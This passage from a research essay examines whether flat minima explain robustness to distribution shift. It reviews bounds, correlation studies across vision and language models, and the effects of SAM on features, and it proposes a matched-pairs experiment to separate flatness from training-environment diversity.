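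They then prove an upper bound on ε that rises with sharpness, which they measure with Petzka and colleagues' formula (squared length of the weights × Hessian trace). The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. It also assumes that the loss varies smoothly within each cell, and that the training example with the highest loss in a cell lies close to a point where the loss is lowest. Like Ma and Ying's inequality, the bound allows a sharp network to be robust. It can also be very loose. In one of their simulations, with 500 examples and 1,000 cells, the sampling term alone is about five times the largest possible loss.

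Their experiments fit the theory better than one might expect from these numbers. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by five of six angles from 0° to 75°, then tested them on the sixth. They used four training methods, with six runs of each. Flatter solutions tended to be more accurate when the left-out angle was 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°. Each of these lies between two training angles, so the test stayed within the range of training.

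Another of their experiments used ridge regression, which fits a line with a penalty β on large weights. As β increased, both sharpness and the damage from a shift fell. A one-weight version shows that this can happen without a wider valley. Suppose the squared inputs average 1, the correct weight is 1, and a shift changes it to −1.

| | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Curvature, including the penalty | 1 | 2 |
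| Squared weight × curvature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss before the shift | 0 | 0.125 |
| Loss after the shift | 2 | 1.125 |

The penalised solution loses less, but the loss curves more sharply around it. It scores as flatter only because its weight is smaller, which also limits how much it loses when the correct answer reverses.

*Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) comes closest to proving that robustness and breadth are the same. Its theorem states that a shift in the data is equivalent to a change in the parameters plus a constant. The paper infers that a network that tolerates any change in its parameters will tolerate the shift. But tolerating any change is a strong condition, since the equivalent change may point in a steep direction or go far outside the valley. The constant can also raise the loss, whatever the valley's shape.

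### Pools of networks where flatness did not help

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, compared sharpness with error in several large pools of networks. They measured sharpness by finding the change in parameters that raised the training loss most, scaling the change in each parameter to its size so that rescaling the layers would not affect the result. They computed the rank correlation between sharpness and error, which is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error.

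| Networks | Changed data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Renditions, sketches and difficult photographs | Near zero, or flatter networks did worse |
| 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | The same | Flatter networks consistently did worse |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on one language task | HANS, a set of misleading sentence pairs | Correlation never above 0.04 |
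| Up to 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Corrupted photographs | No clear trend |

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. Fine-tuning it with a higher learning rate gave flatter but less robust solutions. A plausible explanation is that the higher learning rate also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from a much larger and more varied dataset, and those features had helped it with sketches and other unusual images.

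The learning rate can't explain the results for BERT, an older language model, because these networks differed only in their random seeds. They all did about equally well on ordinary test examples, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. Comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether breadth distinguishes robust solutions from fragile ones when training is otherwise the same, and there was almost no relationship between breadth and robustness.

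The CIFAR-10 results gave some support to the older view. Among ResNets trained with the same kinds of data augmentation, sharper ones tended to have higher error on ordinary test photographs. The relationship did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks trained with different augmentation, and for vision transformers it was weak or reversed even when augmentation was the same.

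### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have linked flatness to better performance on changed data in some settings, but have not shown that it is a reliable guide in general. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed photographs. They compared runs that differed in only one setting, so that large differences in training would not dominate the correlations. Sharpness and sensitivity to inputs were among the best single measures for choosing a network, but how well they worked depended on the architecture and the kind of shift.

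Nakai and colleagues looked for the smallest gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on the changed ones. By this standard, a network that drops from 90% to 80% beats one that drops from 99% to 86%. The standard is close to what robustness means in the LessWrong dispute, but someone choosing a network to use would probably prefer the second, which is more accurate on both sets of images.

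*From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that sharper detectors of synthetic speech had higher error on unfamiliar recordings, with moderate to strong correlations on five of six datasets. Some of the detectors were trained with SAM, so another effect of SAM may have contributed to the correlations.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) tested a new measure of sharpness on the same 56 vision transformers and 72 versions of CLIP. This measure correlated strongly with the gap between training and test performance on ImageNet, while other measures did not. A better measure may reveal relationships that older ones did not show, but this result concerns new examples from the original distribution, not changed data.

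In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama language models on four customer datasets at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company. Among models with the same validation loss, flatness did not reliably predict how well they performed the task. However, the Muon optimiser found flatter solutions than the more common AdamW on all four datasets. Models trained with Muon kept more of their general ability to follow instructions and performed about as well on the task itself.

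*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) also found that flatter language models kept more of their performance on one collection of text after training on a second. They also predicted text from three unfamiliar collections better than a standard model did. But the models in this study had different architectures, and those in the other study were trained with different optimisers, Muon and AdamW, so flatness was not the only thing that varied in either.

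*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) treats flatness as one of three things to control when fine-tuning models that combine images and text. The other two are staying close to the original parameters and keeping the model's features stable when the inputs change. It reports that a method that stabilises features but drifts from the original parameters becomes less accurate on shifted data. This agrees with Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation for CLIP.

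### Why these correlations leave the question open

SAM changes which features a network learns as well as how flat it is. Suppose a network can recognise boats by blue water, which is easy to learn, or by hull shape, which is harder. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) found that SAM's uphill move gives the harder feature more relative weight in the gradient, so the update strengthens that feature more than ordinary training would. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) also argues, from a theoretical model, that SAM learns easy and hard features more evenly. A network that has learned hull shape can still recognise a boat in a car park. If a network trained with SAM does better there, the reason may be that it learned the hull feature, and its flatness may be only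 a by-product.

The choice of measure can also decide which network counts as flatter. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rescaling individual units changes the landscape but not the function. Measures that adjust for scale can still disagree. In a simple linear model, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that one adjusted measure equals the sum of the weights' absolute values, while another equals the largest of them. Lower values mean flatter. Weights of (1, 0, 0) have a value of 1 on both measures, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has 1.5 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so the measures disagree about which is flatter. The first measure is more useful when the right answer depends on a few inputs, and the second when it depends on many, so choosing between them requires knowing something about the data.

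Varied training may affect a network's flatness and its robustness separately. Suppose networks trained in ten environments have a sharpness of around 20 and an error of 30% after a shift, while networks trained in 1,000 have a sharpness of around 5 and an error of 15%. Sharpness and error would correlate strongly across all the networks, even if they were unrelated within each group. Changing environments may also have had separate effects in Petak and colleagues' simulations of gene networks, where they made the networks more tolerant of mutations but not always more tolerant of the environmental change itself.

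### A proposed experiment

To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare networks that are equally broad but trained in different numbers of environments, as in the design proposed below.

A program would generate pictures of objects under many combinations of lighting, background and distance, with each combination counting as an environment. Some networks would train in ten environments, some in 100 and some in 1,000, with the same ten included in every set. Every network would train for the same number of steps on the same total number of pictures. With 100,000 pictures, that means 10,000 from each of ten environments or 100 from each of 1,000. The camera would be upright in every picture.

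After training, the researchers would measure each network's loss and breadth in the ten shared environments. They would then pair networks that matched on both but had trained in different numbers of environments. Training many networks with different seeds and learning rates, using the same range of settings in every group, should produce enough variation to find these pairs. SAM would be better avoided because it affects the features networks learn. The researchers would need several scale-adjusted measures of breadth, and could check each one by rescaling a network's layers and seeing whether the value changes.

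awenonian might object that the present environment of a network trained on 1,000 combinations is all 1,000 of them. The researchers should therefore repeat the matching with loss and breadth measured on each network's own training distribution.

Identical copies of each network would then be tested in three futures, with no further training. In the first, some of the ten shared environments become much more common and others rarer. The second consists of new combinations from the same program, and in the third the camera is upside down. All copies of a network have the same past, so any difference between their results must come from the futures. The details of each future would be chosen at random only after training ends, so that the choice could not affect training.

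| Future | If robustness is only breadth | If varied samples add robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environments in new proportions | Matched networks lose equally | Networks from more environments may lose less, if their losses are more even |
| New environments from the same program | Matched networks lose equally | Networks from more environments lose less |
| Upside-down camera | Matched networks lose equally | No firm prediction |

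The reverse comparison would use networks trained in the same environments but with different breadths. If robustness is only breadth, the broader networks should lose less performance in all three futures. If they lost less only with the upside-down camera, breadth would be helping with a change that the training samples gave no information about.

Wentworth's claim about SGD also concerns the random sampling itself. The researchers could test this by training half the networks in each group with small random batches and half with full-batch descent. If the small-batch networks were more robust only because they were broader, their advantage should disappear in a comparison with full-batch networks of equal breadth.

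The number of pairs needed depends on how much matched networks differ by chance. If the difference in accuracy within pairs has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, about 32 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 12 points, it would take about 280 pairs. The 50-point range among the versions of BERT suggests that a study may sometimes need closer to 280 pairs than 32.

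Existing studies have covered several parts of this design. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the same networks on several kinds of changed data, and O'Neill and colleagues compared flatness at equal loss. *Diverse Weight Averaging* compared solutions of roughly equal flatness, but these differed in training method rather than in number of environments. The CoinRun experiments varied the number of environments and tested agents on new ones, but did not match the agents on flatness. None of these studies compared networks matched on flatness that differed only in the number of training environments.

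If training in more environments always changed breadth so much that the groups didn't overlap, there would be no pairs to compare, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.
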